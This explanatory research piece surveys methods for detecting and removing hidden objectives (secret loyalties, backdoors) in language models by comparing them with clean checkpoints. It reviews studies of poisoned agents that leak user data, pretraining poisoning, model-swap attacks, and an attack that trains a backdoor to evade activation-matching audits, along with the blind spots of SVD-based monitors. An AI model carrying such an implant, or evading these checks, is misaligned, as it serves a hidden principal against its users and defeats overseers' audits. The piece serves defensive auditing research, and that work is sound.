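# Removing a hidden objective from a language model by comparing it with a clean checkpoint

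## What an insider can add during post-training, and what a defender can compare

An implanted objective is a goal or behavior that someone has secretly trained into an AI model. One proposed defense is to compare the model with a copy saved during training, before the tampering. A defender who has such a copy can look for what changed, then try to reverse the harmful changes and keep the rest.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company can edit the examples that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Most of these examples teach coding and conversation. The engineer adds others in which the assistant secretly serves one of the company's executives. In one, a summary of a board dispute leaves out the executive's weakest argument. In another, a list of possible suppliers puts the executive's other firm near the top. The company trains on the whole mixture in one run. The new model codes and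 chats better than its predecessor, so it scores higher on tests. It also favors the executive when it predicts that nobody will notice.

The case is fictional, but *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler, real one. The researchers took a model with 7 billion weights and trained it as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. They used about 4,000 records of retail customer service, 5% of which also trained the agent to send a user's personal details to an outside server whenever a certain text appeared. Training raised the share of test tasks the model completed from 22.6% to 43.8%, but the model also leaked the details in every test that contained the text. The gain presumably came from the clean records, since in a related experiment poisoned models did about as well as models trained only on clean data. Someone who checked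 only the task scores would have thought the training had gone well. Screening the data would not have helped much either, because when Boisvert and colleagues ran four off-the-shelf safety filters over directly poisoned records, none flagged more than 7.8% of the malicious ones.

Their attackers were outsiders who planted instructions in a tool's output and relied on a model that collected records to obey them. An insider has an easier job. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes internal access. An insider can also study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly than web text, which they already know is a target. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) worries most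 about senior executives and technical leads, who can often bypass security rules, and about states that have covertly placed or recruited staff.

Insider interference with training has at least one public precedent. In October 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training, Fortune (2024) reported. The company then sued, alleging that the intern had sabotaged a research project in June and July of that year because of a grievance over the allocation of resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Such sabotage is cruder than planting a hidden goal, but security teams now treat the subtler attack as a practical concern too. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can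 lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

### Weights, activations and what two checkpoints reveal

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output. Most are stored in large matrices. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Pretraining first teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across a large corpus. Post-training is the training that follows, mainly fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

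Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrices unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is a product BA, up to a constant factor, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the rank) is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used adapters of that rank to give models a narrow hidden loyalty to one politician.

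Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a text, so they depend on both the text and the weights. In most language models, activations pass from layer to layer mainly through the residual stream, which is a long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer adds its output to this vector.

These parts give a defender several things to compare, a practice researchers call model diffing. The defender can subtract one checkpoint's weights from the other's, which requires no input text. Feeding the same text to both models and subtracting their residual-stream vectors shows where their processing diverges. The defender can also look for features that only one model has, where features are recurring patterns in the activations that researchers can often name. Finally, the defender can compare the models' outputs, which are the probabilities each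 assigns to the next token.

The weight difference contains everything training did to the model, but it consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. Activations and outputs are easier to interpret, but the defender can compare them only on the texts they thought to try. If the executive's assistant behaves normally on all of those texts, its outputs may contain little evidence of the hidden objective.

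### Secret loyalties and ordinary backdoors

The fictional assistant has a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say a model has a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. They call that actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, the principal. Their summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

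The added condition matters for a borderline case the paper discusses. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and resulted from the model's information about its own origin. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, although users would have seen the same answers if the behavior had been intended.

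Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action space breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty switches on only in response to a particular token, password or signal, while the broadest kind has the model assess every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action space breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active. The model may have one pre-specified action, such as inserting a certain vulnerability into code, or it may choose whatever would best serve the principal.

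| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **A set trigger activates it** | Fixed-trigger backdoor: a certain string makes the model insert one particular vulnerability | Password-triggered loyalty: after the password, the model helps the principal by any means it finds |
| **The model judges when to act** | The model works out which software belongs to the principal's rivals, and always inserts the same vulnerability there | Judgment-based objective: the model looks for opportunities and decides what to do with each |

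Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a fixed-trigger backdoor to a conditional instruction to do a particular thing on seeing a particular phrase. The trigger can also be a topic, as long as the attacker has decided in advance how the model will respond to it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats password triggers separately, because an insider could place the password in a codebase or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) after the model has passed its tests. Real examples need not fit one type exactly. Lamerton and Roger's models react to a kind of user rather than a string, but their harmful response is always encouragement to extreme action.

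A fixed trigger gives the defender a consistent pattern to search for. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Neural Cleanse, a method for classifiers that looks for the smallest input change needed to produce each possible class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the trigger has probably created a shortcut to it. A judgment-based objective may leave no such shortcut. The model could help its principal in one conversation but not in a nearly identical one that it judged riskier, even though the attacker never specified either decision.

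### Abilities shared with honest work

To act on a judgment-based objective, a model has to know who the principal is, estimate what that person wants, recognize an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery, and find an action that suits the circumstances. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives much the same list and points out that an ordinary backdoor needs none of these abilities. The backdoor needs only a learned association between a trigger and a response.

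Nothing on the list is unique to disloyal models. An honest agent also has a principal, the person it openly works for, and must tell that person apart from everyone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives agents explicit rules for this. An agent negotiating a sale for a client whose lowest price is $12,000 must neither name that figure nor accept it, and it must keep the client's private information from a stranger who claims to be the manager. But it should freely give the client the same information if the client asks for a document. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which covers training agents for such work, also requires a model to judge whose interests it represents and who may see what. Honest agents need to assess risk too, since a coding agent would be useless if it could not tell a harmless command from one that deletes a database.

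A defender who damaged these abilities would stop the executive's secret assistant from scheming but also ruin the honest negotiator. This is the main reason to expect that a judgment-based objective will be hard to separate from useful skills. Researchers call this problem entanglement, the degree to which two things a model has learned share the same weights or internal representations.

Banerjee and Aarne remark that the same poisoning technique might produce a crude backdoor in a weak model and a sophisticated loyalty in a strong one, because the outcome depends mainly on the model's capability. If they are right, the poisoned examples may not have to teach planning or risk assessment. The model would already have those abilities from pretraining and honest post-training, and the implant would add only a disposition to give one person's interests special weight. That disposition could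 be a small change, which a defender could in principle remove without affecting those abilities.

The evidence does not settle which picture is closer to the truth. Under matched training conditions, Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor reached nearly 100% activation in fewer than 1,000 samples. The loyalty they trained took much longer, which they attribute to its complexity. This suggests that a loyalty involves more learning than a simple association, but it is unclear how much of that learning affects shared abilities. Kwon and colleagues see a clear target for inspection in whether one entity guides the model's actions in a way that comparable entities do not. They warn that this may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the entity. A model that knows a lot about a famous executive will represent that executive distinctly whether or not it is loyal to them.

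### The part of the difference to remove

Let θ stand for the complete list of a model's weights. The defender has a suspect model with weights θ_S, and a clean reference, a checkpoint believed to lack the objective, with weights θ_0. Then

θ_S = θ_0 + τ

where τ is the weight difference, also called the task vector. For a single matrix the same relation is W_S = W_0 + ΔW. Both models must have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Given that, the equation is exact, since τ is simply whatever the subtraction yields.

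Subtracting all of τ returns the model to θ_0. If the reference was clean, this removes the hidden objective, but it also removes everything else the model learned after θ_0. Boisvert and colleagues' agent would drop from completing 43.8% of its tasks to 22.6%, and a commercial assistant reset to its pretraining checkpoint would barely function as an assistant. The defender therefore wants to subtract only part of τ.

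Which part? Imagine the company's training run repeated without the engineer's examples, and call the resulting weights θ_C. Then

τ = (θ_C − θ_0) + (θ_S − θ_C)

The first bracket is the useful learning, and the second is what the poisoned examples changed. The defender wants to subtract the second bracket but can't compute it, because nobody trained θ_C. The definition is also a little loose, because two runs on identical data end at somewhat different weights if they process the examples in a different order.

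How much this matters depends on when the insider acted. Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty is most likely to survive if the attacker inserts it at the end of training, when no later training can erode it. But if the attacker added the loyalty in a separate final stage, a checkpoint saved just before that stage is a good stand-in for θ_C, and the company loses little by returning to it. Joint training, where the model learns the objective and the skills from one mixed dataset in one run, offers no such checkpoint, because a copy saved partway through will usually contain some of both. The defender then has to separate the objective from the skills in τ by analysis, and how cleanly they separate depends on entanglement and on a formal condition called weight disentanglement.

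The equation also applies only if the implant is in τ. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then post-trained the models on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, still ran the attacker's command in roughly 92% of triggered tests. If a defender used that model's pretrained checkpoint as θ_0, both checkpoints would contain the backdoor, and subtracting τ would leave it in place.

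### Detecting, identifying and removing

A defender may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. Detection means establishing that someone implanted something, so the defender needs a sign that τ includes something the declared training data would not explain. A nonzero τ is not such a sign, because all fine-tuning produces one. A judgment-based objective may provide a sign that a dormant backdoor does not. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that when a model considers helping its principal and decides against it, the deliberation may leave traces in its activations even if the output is innocent.

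Identifying a hidden objective means finding out who benefits, under what conditions the model acts, and what it does. If the objective has a fixed trigger, the defender can easily check a guess by entering the string and observing the response. Checking a suspected loyalty takes many varied scenarios, with other people substituted for the suspected principal as controls. But there are fewer guesses to check. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider with access to training infrastructure, whereas a trigger string could be almost anything. The short list helps much less if a password triggers the loyalty, because testing the right principal without the password may show nothing.

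What the model learns may also differ from what the attacker intended. In Banerjee's example, someone tries to train a narrow loyalty to Kim Jong Un and gets a model that supports authoritarian governments in general. Banerjee thinks current evidence gives little reason to expect this often, but when it happens, a defender who tests only for favoritism toward Kim will describe the objective too narrowly.

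Removing a hidden objective means producing a model that no longer pursues it and still has its skills. This does not strictly require identifying the objective, since going back to a clean θ_0 removes even one that nobody has described. Identifying the objective also doesn't guarantee that the defender can remove it, since the defender may know the executive's name but not which weights to change. Kwon and colleagues list as an open problem whether a defender can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. If the objective is judgment-based, the result is also hard to test, because there is no single input on which the repaired model must behave well. A defender who subtracts too little may leave a model that still favors the executive in situations no test covered, while subtracting too much also removes the coding ability that justified the training run.

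## Choosing the clean reference

An ideal reference would match the suspect model in everything except the hidden objective, though no real reference does. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to be clean, but it also lacks more of the legitimate training, so more of its difference from the suspect model is unrelated to the objective.

### Five stages with tampering in the third

Suppose a company post-trains a model in five stages. Stage one teaches conversation, stage two trains on people's preferences between answers, stage three turns the model into a coding agent, stage four uses reinforcement learning on mathematics, and stage five teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The engineer from the earlier example tampers only with stage three, where 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples favor the executive.

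C0 is the pretrained model, and C1 to C5 are the checkpoints after each stage. The company releases C5. L1 to L5 are the legitimate learning in each stage, and H is the change that the 2,000 examples caused, so stage three adds L3 + H. The defender's choice of which two models to compare determines which of these changes the difference contains.

| Comparison | What the difference contains |
|---|---|
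| C5 minus C0, the pretrained base | L1 + L2 + L3 + H + L4 + L5 |
| C5 minus C2, the last checkpoint before the tampering | L3 + H + L4 + L5 |
| C3 minus C2, the checkpoints on either side of stage three | L3 + H |
| C3 minus C3′, a sibling that skipped the 2,000 examples | H + N, where N is random variation between runs |
| C5 minus C3, a checkpoint saved too late | L4 + L5 |
| C5 against another company's model | Usually no meaningful weight difference; the outputs differ wherever the two companies' choices did |

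C0 is usually the easiest reference to get because the developer already has it. An insider who can edit only post-training data also cannot have put anything in it. Outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses two open families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, for which anyone can download the base model and a checkpoint from each later stage. If a model is available only through a company's interface, outsiders have no base model to compare it with. The drawback of C0 is that H is only one of six terms in the comparison.

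A defender who suspects stage three can use C2 instead. If the company kept both C2 and C3, the defender should compare those two, because that also excludes L4 and L5. Keeping a checkpoint requires only storage, about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes per weight. But C2 and C3 still differ by L3, since 98,000 of the examples in stage three were legitimate training in writing and testing code. Saving checkpoints more often would not help, because the examples are shuffled and a batch of 128 contains two or three poisoned ones on average.

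The defender also has to trust everything before C2 and pick the right stage. If the engineer had acted in stage two, C2 would already contain the objective, and most of it would cancel out of the difference. A defender who does not know the stage can compare each consecutive pair of checkpoints, but this requires five investigations. Stages four and five may also have weakened or reshaped the objective, in which case the H between C2 and C3 would not exactly match the H in the released model.

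### Training a clean sibling

The company gets C3′ by going back to C2 and repeating stage three without the suspect examples. Some researchers call the difference between C3 and C3′ a backdoor vector. This takes one training run, or three if the company wants C5′, a clean version of C5. A company that has trained C5′ might simply release it, so the choice between subtraction and retraining depends partly on the cost of these runs.

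The defender must also know which examples to leave out. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples, even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behavior it produced. If a filter misses the poisoned examples, the sibling learns the objective too, and the comparison shows almost nothing. Dropping every example the engineer could have edited would be safer. But if that means dropping 10,000 examples, 8,000 of which are clean, the difference between the models will also include whatever the clean ones taught.

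In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reference directly. They built model organisms, which are models given a known unusual behavior to test detection methods. One group of models had learned false facts about baking cakes, another favored Italian food, and a third mentioned submarines in military contexts. For some versions, the researchers added training for the behavior to a real stage of OLMo 2's post-training, so these versions imitate the engineer's attack fairly well. Each of these training runs took about four hours on four H100 chips for a model with 1 billion weights.

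Szablewski and colleagues then used two references, the checkpoint from before that stage and a clean rerun of the stage with the data in a different order. Two of their three methods often gave roughly similar results with either reference. One of these has a second language model describe the activations in words, and the other adds the activation difference to the model while it writes. The third method, which translates activation differences into likely next words, gave widely different results with the two references. So a clean rerun does not reliably make the behavior easier to see than the earlier checkpoint does, although these were small models with harmless quirks and only one stage of legitimate learning to exclude. Any reference worked better than none, but they warn that many frontier models have no natural reference.

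A defender who has a clean model may still struggle to find what was hidden in the compromised one. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues played an auditing game in which one team supplied a clean model and a compromised one, and another team had to tell them apart. In three rounds, the auditors had the weights of both language models. One compromised model gave false hope about incurable diseases, one promoted Tide detergent, and one had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The auditors mostly needed hints to find these behaviors. Comparing how well the models predicted text did expose the missing Harry Potter knowledge, but only after a strong hint about where to look. The auditors' job was harder than a defender's in one respect, because they weren't told which model was clean.

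An unrelated model from another company is easy to obtain, and the insider probably never had access to it. But its weights are of little use for comparison, because most such models have a different architecture, and even models with the same architecture usually store their features in different places if they were pretrained separately. The defender can instead compare the models' outputs, or find a way to align their activations and then compare those.

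### How a reference can fail

The base may already contain the objective, as in Zhang's experiment with poisoned pretraining data. An attacker doesn't need much data for this. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Switching to another company's model does not entirely avoid the problem, because companies collect much of the same public text. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1 learned from that text how to get around its own safety guardrails. Any other developer that trained on those repositories could have picked up the same text.

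An insider might also change the stored files. Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swap attacks, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. If the engineer replaced C2 with a copy that already favored the executive, comparing C2 with C3 would reveal little. Banerjee and Aarne propose signing each checkpoint and recording a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. This shows that C2 is the same file the company saved in March, say, but not that the file was clean then. The defense also depends on who controls the signing keys and the records. A company worried about its own executives would need someone outside their authority to hold the keys and records.

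The training logs matter as much as the checkpoints, because the defender relies on them to know which data went into which stage. One way to check the logs is to restart from C2, replay the logged batches, and see whether the result is C3. An exact match would be strong evidence that the log is complete. A close but inexact match is harder to interpret, since small numerical differences between machines can grow during training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) studies this by copying a training run, changing the copy's weights or optimizer state by as little as one part in a million, and feeding both runs the same batches. The two runs still diverge. An auditor who gets a slightly different C3 therefore has to judge whether the gap is too large for numerical differences to explain.

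Honest reruns differ by more than this if they also shuffle the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. A sibling starts from the same C2, so in full fine-tuning its starting weights don't vary, but in these results data order alone produced most of the spread.

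Differences in behavior can be large enough to look suspicious. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned five times on the same data with the same settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on a test of harmfulness. Overall scores can also hide variation, since two models with equal accuracy may get different questions right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found substantial variation in both overall scores and individual answers on standard language tests. By contrast, when Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-baking models with three data orders, their detection methods gave nearly the same scores each time, though this stability is not very informative because the methods rarely found the cake-baking behavior in any version.

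Training several siblings helps, but only up to a point. Assume that each run adds independent noise with variance σ² to a given weight. Subtracting one sibling from the suspect model then leaves noise with variance 2σ², and subtracting the average of n siblings leaves

σ²(1 + 1/n)

Four siblings reduce the variance from 2σ² to 1.25σ², but adding more can't bring it below σ², because the suspect model's own noise remains. The siblings are perhaps more useful as a baseline for normal variation. If the suspect model differs from them no more than they differ from one another, the defender has little reason to blame the difference on tampering.

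### Matching a public model to the suspect

When no clean twin exists, a defender can try to make a substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is the residual-stream vector at layer l for the last token of prompt x, training minimizes the average over prompts of

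Σ_l ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

The anchor learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests, but not the hidden behavior, because ordinary prompts presumably never trigger it. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts each time. In all eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts on their better measure. A defender would not normally know the trigger, so the results for related prompts matter more. One model produced a Voldemort quote whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the quote but still scored 6 standard deviations above average,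 and prompts gushing about other fictional series scored 2.7 above, so someone reading the highest-scoring prompts could guess the trigger.

The method did worse on two Chinese models that the researchers checked for political censorship. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The method also gives little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since such a string has no related topics. The researchers tested an attack that trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. They tested this attack on only one backdoor.

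The clean reference does not have to be the suspect model's ancestor. For several suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately used a reference that only belonged to the same base family, and the triggers still stood out. However, two separately trained assistants refuse different requests, so some disagreement on sensitive prompts is expected even without tampering, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish it from disagreement caused by tampering.

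A judgment-based objective poses a more basic problem. The researchers acknowledge that the method works only if the hidden computation is absent from ordinary conversations. A broadly loyal assistant might check every conversation for a chance to help its executive. The anchor would then learn to imitate the checking along with everything else, and the disagreement would shrink where the defender hoped to find it. The rarer step of acting on an opportunity might still be visible, provided the test prompts include one.

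### Ranking what the suspect model writes

Perplexity differencing uses only text and the probabilities models assign to it. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

which is low when a model finds the text predictable. The defender takes about 10,000 three-token fragments from web pages, code or other general text, and has the suspect model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. In one version, the fragment begins the model's answer to the request "Tell me anything." Both the suspect and a reference model then score every continuation. Those that the suspect finds predictable and the reference finds surprising go to the top of the list, and a person or another model reads them.

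Tests of the method covered 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, including models with backdoors, false beliefs and concealed goals. For the vast majority, the top of the list revealed the behavior. If a backdoor made the model produce a fixed sentence, that sentence usually came first, even without the trigger. The method worked best with the checkpoint from before fine-tuning as the reference, but unrelated models from other families revealed the behaviors nearly as often. On AuditBench, a benchmark with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, an AI investigator that could read the lists identified the behavior 73% of the time on average. It outperformed investigators with any previously tested tool, whether the reference was the suspect's own base or an unrelated OLMo 3 model.

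Unrelated references probably work here because the hidden behaviors also appear where the models were supposed to act normally. Fine-tuning made the models more likely to mention cakes or recite a backdoor's output in such places, and almost any other model would assign that text a low probability. The developers regard this as a flaw in the model organisms and expect that a strategically deceptive model would not reveal its aims in response to random fragments. The method also failed on models that deliberately underperform on tests. It would probably also miss a loyalty that shows up mainly in what a model leaves out, although reversing the roles may help. When the developers had the reference write the text and looked for passages to which the suspect model assigned a low probability, they found that AuditBench's secretly loyal model avoided certain statements about the United States.

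### Letting an agent search for differences

A language model can also compare the two models' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found that this performs about as well as a method based on internal features (*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, 2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind extended the idea in 2026 with "diffing agents", which write their own prompts. An agent has up to ten turns to question both models and can request five answers to a prompt at a time. It must either report a difference it has checked or conclude that there is none.

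The agents rarely reported differences between identical models. When the researchers gave one of two copies a subtle habit, such as indenting Python code differently, agents that saw both copies almost always did better than agents that saw only the altered one. The agents were better at noticing what had changed than at working out what triggered it. In one test, the model changed its indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the new indentation but didn't connect it to animals.

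The team then compared Gemma 2 9B with a model organism built from it that assumes the user is a woman, for example when asked what to wear to a wedding. The agents found several differences, and those the researchers spot-checked seemed real. The altered model wrote short, plain paragraphs where the original used headings and bullet points. It also answered logic puzzles without showing its work and less often mentioned being an AI when discussing medical or other safety-critical matters. None of the reported differences concerned the user's gender. Perplexity differencing also had trouble with a model of this kind, and the top 100 continuations it produced showed no clear sign of the behavior.

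Google DeepMind's researchers blame the model organism rather than the agents. They suspect that fine-tuning a model to have one odd behavior tends to change it in other ways, often making it slightly less capable, and that some of these side effects are easier to notice than the intended behavior. That explanation fits the results, but a defender would face the same problem on a larger scale, because five stages of real post-training change a model far more than one narrow fine-tune does. An agent comparing C5 with C0 would have many true but harmless differences to report before it reached the executive. A closer reference, such as a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, would remove some of them. That control would probably share the short paragraphs but not the assumption about gender.

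## Reading the weight difference directly

A defender who reads the weight difference needs no prompts, unlike an agent that compares outputs, but has to make sense of millions of unlabeled numbers. For a single matrix, a standard first step is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the difference ΔW into simple pieces and ranks them by size.

### Splitting a matrix into components

SVD rewrites the difference as

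ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term in the sum is a component. The vector v_i is a pattern in the matrix's input, u_i is the direction the component adds to the output when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ_i is the component's strength. The v_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u_i. By convention, σ_1 is the largest singular value.

If the matrix receives an activation a, training has changed its output by

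ΔW a = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

The dot product v_i · a measures how much of pattern i the input contains. If σ_1 is 10 and v_1 · a is 0.5, the matrix adds 5 more units of u_1 than before. If the input contains none of the pattern, that component adds nothing. In the best case for a defender, v_1 would match the executive's name, u_1 would push the model toward favorable treatment, and no other component would matter.

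With LoRA, the factors B and A are already small, but reading them directly can't replace this step because they aren't unique. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so a single column of B has no fixed meaning. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) solves this by applying a QR decomposition, which gives the factors perpendicular columns, and then SVD. Every factorization of the same update then yields the same components. A network trained on these components could classify adapters and predict their performance without running the base model, so the components contain usable information about behavior.

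How much of the change sits in the top component? The ordinary rank of a matrix counts the singular values that are not zero, however small they are. Stable rank takes their size into account:

stable rank = (Σ_i σ_i²) / σ_1²

A matrix with singular values (10, 2, 1) has a stable rank of (100 + 4 + 1)/100 = 1.05, and one with singular values (5, 5, 5) has a stable rank of (25 + 25 + 25)/25 = 3. Both have an ordinary rank of 3. Keeping only the top component preserves 95% of the first matrix, measured by the sum of squares, and 33% of the second. The second matrix has no unique top component, because its three equally strong directions can be rotated into one another in the SVD without changing the matrix.

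A weight difference can have a low stable rank even when training taught the model more than one thing. Suppose the poisoned examples add a change that responds to input x and writes direction p, while the coding examples add one that responds to y and writes q. Both have strength 10, and x and y are at right angles, but p and q are only 60 degrees apart. SVD always returns perpendicular directions, so it cannot return p and q. Its top component has strength 12.2, responds equally to x and y, and writes a blend of p and q. The second has strength 7.1 and writes their difference. The stable rank is only 1.33, yet each component contains the objective and the coding skill in equal parts.

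### Monitoring a model along its new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use SVD to detect a backdoor when someone triggers it. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write into the residual stream: the output projection of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the down-projection of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They subtract the reference's version from each matrix and keep the 20 strongest u_i of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.

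They then run the suspect model on ordinary conversations and record, for each direction u_i, the lowest and highest cosine similarity between u_i and any token's activation. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If a later input produces a similarity outside the recorded range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include it.

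False alarms should be rare even with this many directions. If n conversations all come from the same source, the newest one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along a given direction. Across t directions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested versions of Llama 2 7B that obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered completions, with false positives below 1% on both ordinary conversations and exam questions. In the ninth, where the triggers were "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", it flagged only 67%. The researchers attribute this to "2024" and "OpenAI", which appear so often in ordinary conversation that they had already widened the normal ranges. When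 the researchers repeated the training with rarer words such as "RichDuck", the share of prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words are probably not the whole explanation.

Five of the models learned a backdoor jointly with safety training, because other researchers had poisoned the human feedback used in their reinforcement learning. The reference was the raw pretrained Llama 2, so the weight difference contained both the safety training and the backdoor. The monitor still flagged at least 99% of triggered completions for each model. The overall size of the change in activations was a much less reliable signal, catching between 11.5% and 97% of triggered prompts, because safety training also changes activations a great deal. The monitor could distinguish the two causes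 because it looked along separate directions.

In one of these five models, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a defender who read only the top component of that matrix would have missed it.

The clean reference mattered too. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the suspect model's weights without subtracting the clean model's, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt for two of the five models. For another, it caught 7%, no better than chance at the false positive rate they allowed.

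These are good results for fixed triggers, and a simple case suggests why. When gradient descent adjusts a matrix to change its output on an input v, each step adds an output direction times vᵀ. If v is the same at every step, the steps add up to a single component. A trigger string comes close to this because it puts something similar into the activations of every poisoned example. The engineer's examples, which include board disputes, supplier lists and perhaps hiring memos, have less in common, so their updates may spread over many components, which would also make them harder to subtract.

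The backdoors in these tests all had set words or a set topic as triggers, and some were also easy to find because the trigger was so common in the training data. For the models that Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned themselves, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the complete trigger. By contrast, 2% of the examples in the fictional company's third stage favor the executive.

A defender also cannot use a monitor to find a backdoor's trigger before release, although the monitor can stop the backdoor the first time someone uses it. Like the method that matches a public model to the suspect, a monitor could miss a broadly active loyalty, because the calibration would record the loyalty's activity as normal.

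### Looking for meaning in the directions

A direction is a list of several thousand numbers, so the defender has to interpret it, either by decoding it into words or by finding the texts that activate it most. Zhong and Raghunathan took the second approach with three public assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. They ran a million conversations through each assistant and collected those with the highest and lowest activations along every direction. GPT-5.1 then summarized ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words.

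Some of the summaries matched the models' actual behavior. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emojis, while the other models had one or two each. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Only about 0.1% of a sample of OLMo's public training data concerned Midjourney, so fairly rare training material can produce a detectable direction.

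Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled OLMo data was about politics, yet no summary of an OLMo direction mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data may be present without changing the model's behavior much. The summaries may also have omitted political content. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese political doctrine. The other eight covered programming, Japanese, a menu and the First World War. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. If a direction responded to the executive in a few conversations and to unrelated things in the rest, its summary could easily leave the executive out.

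A defender would face this situation after real post-training. Many of the summaries describe punctuation, word endings or a mixture of languages, and it is hard to tell whether the directions they summarize are unimportant or just badly described.

### Removing directions while the model runs

The same directions can also be used to intervene. If an input produces an unusual similarity with u_i, the defender can delete that part of the activation before the next layer receives it:

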